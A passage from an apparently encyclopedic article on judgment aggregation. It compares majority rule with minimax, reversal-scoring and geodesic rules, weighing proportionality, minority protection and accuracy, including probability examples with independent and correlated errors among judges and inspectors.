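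*Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions* (2024) develops this proportional idea for connected questions, where a fair division may not exist. Suppose two questions must get opposite answers, and half of the group wants "yes, no" while the other half wants "no, yes". Each half could claim one decision, but every permitted outcome gives one half both and the other neither. The paper therefore judges an outcome by whether groups that could still ask for a different permitted outcome already have enough say.

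Majoritarians can also protect minorities without changing the rule for everything else. A group can exempt certain decisions from voting, or require more than a simple majority for them, as quota rules do. This works for interests that people can name in advance, such as a member's religious practice or property. It does not help in the student union, where a few people may dislike all the paintings even though nobody has a right to any particular one.

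Nehring and Pivato name democracy, self-government and political stability as possible reasons to let the most widely shared view prevail. When the questions are unconnected, following the majority on each one also minimizes the total number of disagreements. In the five-person example with p and q, the majority's position leaves three disagreements and the minimax outcome leaves four. A group that accepts the extra disagreement has to think that a second disagreement for one person is worse than a first one for each of several others. That is plausible when members must live with the result and can be badly hurt by it, as in a shared home, but much less plausible for a court, whose judges do not suffer when they are outvoted.

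### Accuracy

When there is a correct answer, spreading disappointment evenly does not matter. Suppose the five people judging p and q are each right 70 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and each proposition was initially as likely to be true as false. The three-to-two vote for q then makes it 70 percent likely to be true, so the minimax rule is probably wrong to deny it. If the vote were 300 to two, the rule would almost certainly be wrong. In a large group whose members are competent on every question and err independently, a rule is nearly always wrong when it departs from the majority.

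Reversal scoring does no better on the bench of five, even though it uses more information. If the judges are right 70 percent of the time about each condition, the chance that there was neither a contract nor a breach is 49 percent, while each of the two positions the rule returns has only a 21 percent chance of being correct.

The assumption of independent errors matters in the example of the eleven inspectors. If each inspector is right about each sample 70 percent of the time, independently, the six-to-five vote on p makes the majority's position more than twice as likely as the one that the geodesic rule returns. But an inspector's errors may be linked, for example because every judgment depends on choosing the right test. Suppose each inspector has a 30 percent chance of reaching the correct position and a 10 percent chance of reaching each of the seven wrong ones. A position that three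 inspectors hold is then three times as likely to be true as one that two hold, so the geodesic rule makes the better choice and the majority is probably wrong. Costantini and colleagues note that Hartmann and Sprenger defended the plurality-voter rule on grounds of accuracy.

Inspectors can find out which assumption fits them by comparing their past reports with laboratory results. If inspectors who misjudged one sample did no worse than their colleagues on the other samples, the majority is the better guide.
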